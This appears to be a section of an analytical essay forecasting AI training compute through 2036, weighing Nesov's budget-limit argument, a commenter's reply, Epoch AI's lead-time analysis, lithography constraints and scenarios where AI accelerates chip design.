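Nesov argues that training compute will slow sharply around the end of this decade because budgets can't keep growing. He compares training systems built two years apart: about 24,000 A100s in 2022, 100,000 H100s in 2024 and 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. Their 16-bit speed grew 3.55× a year, while the cost of a system recently grew 2.35× a year. If cost keeps growing at that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he considers out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

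Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4× a year. Nesov expects compute to grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would then take until about 2050. His projected training run for 2028 uses 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. At 1.4× a year, that would grow to 7.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2036, about two thirds of the middle case at the same precision.

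A commenter on the post objected that this overstates the slowdown, because chipmakers' profit margins would probably shrink if spending stopped growing, and factories could still expand. The commenter estimated total growth of 1.56× a year, combining 1.3× from production with 1.2× from better chips. Nesov replied that eliminating the avoidable margins would save less than three years out of 22. They later agreed that the second 2,000-fold increase might come around 2045. At 1.56× a year, training runs would grow from Nesov's 2028 figure to about 1.8 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2036, so Nesov's estimate and the commenter's fall on either side of the middle case.

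Nesov's starting point looks high. He expected the 2026 system to train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, over four times Astra's figure, though Astra seems to have used only about 100,000 Blackwell chips. His argument about money has held up better. Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast, but a $770 billion system would still cost 17 times the company's annualized revenue in May 2026.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to expect slower growth. A developer can rent chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A large data centre takes one to three years, and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute therefore adds about a year to the wait before investors can see whether the last expansion paid off. On that basis, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive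 around 2035 instead of 2030.

OpenAI's spending shows no sign of this yet. The company planned to triple its spending in 2026, faster than the 2.2× a year that Epoch AI assumed. A trillion-dollar cluster by 2035 also fits the middle case, in which it would account for about 8% of the cost of building the world's AI data centres.

Europe 2031 projects 370 GW of AI data centres by 2031, more than the middle case has in 2036. It projects this even though it expects growth in AI compute to slow from about 2.2× a year now to 1.25× a year by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It estimates that these machines could support 390 to 430 GW by 2031 if half their output went to AI.

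That calculation suggests that lithography would allow such growth, but adding 340 GW at $45,000 per kilowatt would cost about $15 trillion over five or six years. If investors provide that much, spending will probably be closer to the high case than the middle one.

### If AI speeds up its own hardware

AI could invalidate all of these estimates by designing better chips or making much larger investments worthwhile. In Dean's forecast, AI companies automate the design of specialised chips in 2027, but this raises the average chip's performance per unit area from 2.2 to only 2.4 times the H100's, a gain of 9%. The gain is small, according to Dean, because further improvements are increasingly hard to find and companies would direct most of their automated research elsewhere. In the same scenario, AI makes AI research 2,000 times faster by the end of 2027, yet this extremely rapid software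 progress has little effect on hardware in the short term.

A decade leaves more time for new designs to reach factories. Suppose price-performance improves by 1.3× a year until 2031 and then at twice the pace, or 1.69× a year. By 2036 it would be 3.7 times as high as in the middle case. That is a large gain, but spending or one developer's share of the chips could make a bigger difference.

Investment could respond more strongly. GATE, the economic model of AI automation, implies that the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Epoch AI calls that prediction dubious because returns are very uncertain and the model doesn't explicitly include delays such as building factories. Those delays would matter less by 2036. If spending reached $25 trillion a year by then, it would be about eight times the middle case, and at $45,000 per kilowatt, each year's purchases would need about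 560 GW of new capacity.

Together, the faster hardware progress and the higher spending would raise the middle training run about 30-fold, to 1.3 × 10³² FLOP. Growth of 5× a year from Astra would require 70 times as much compute as that.
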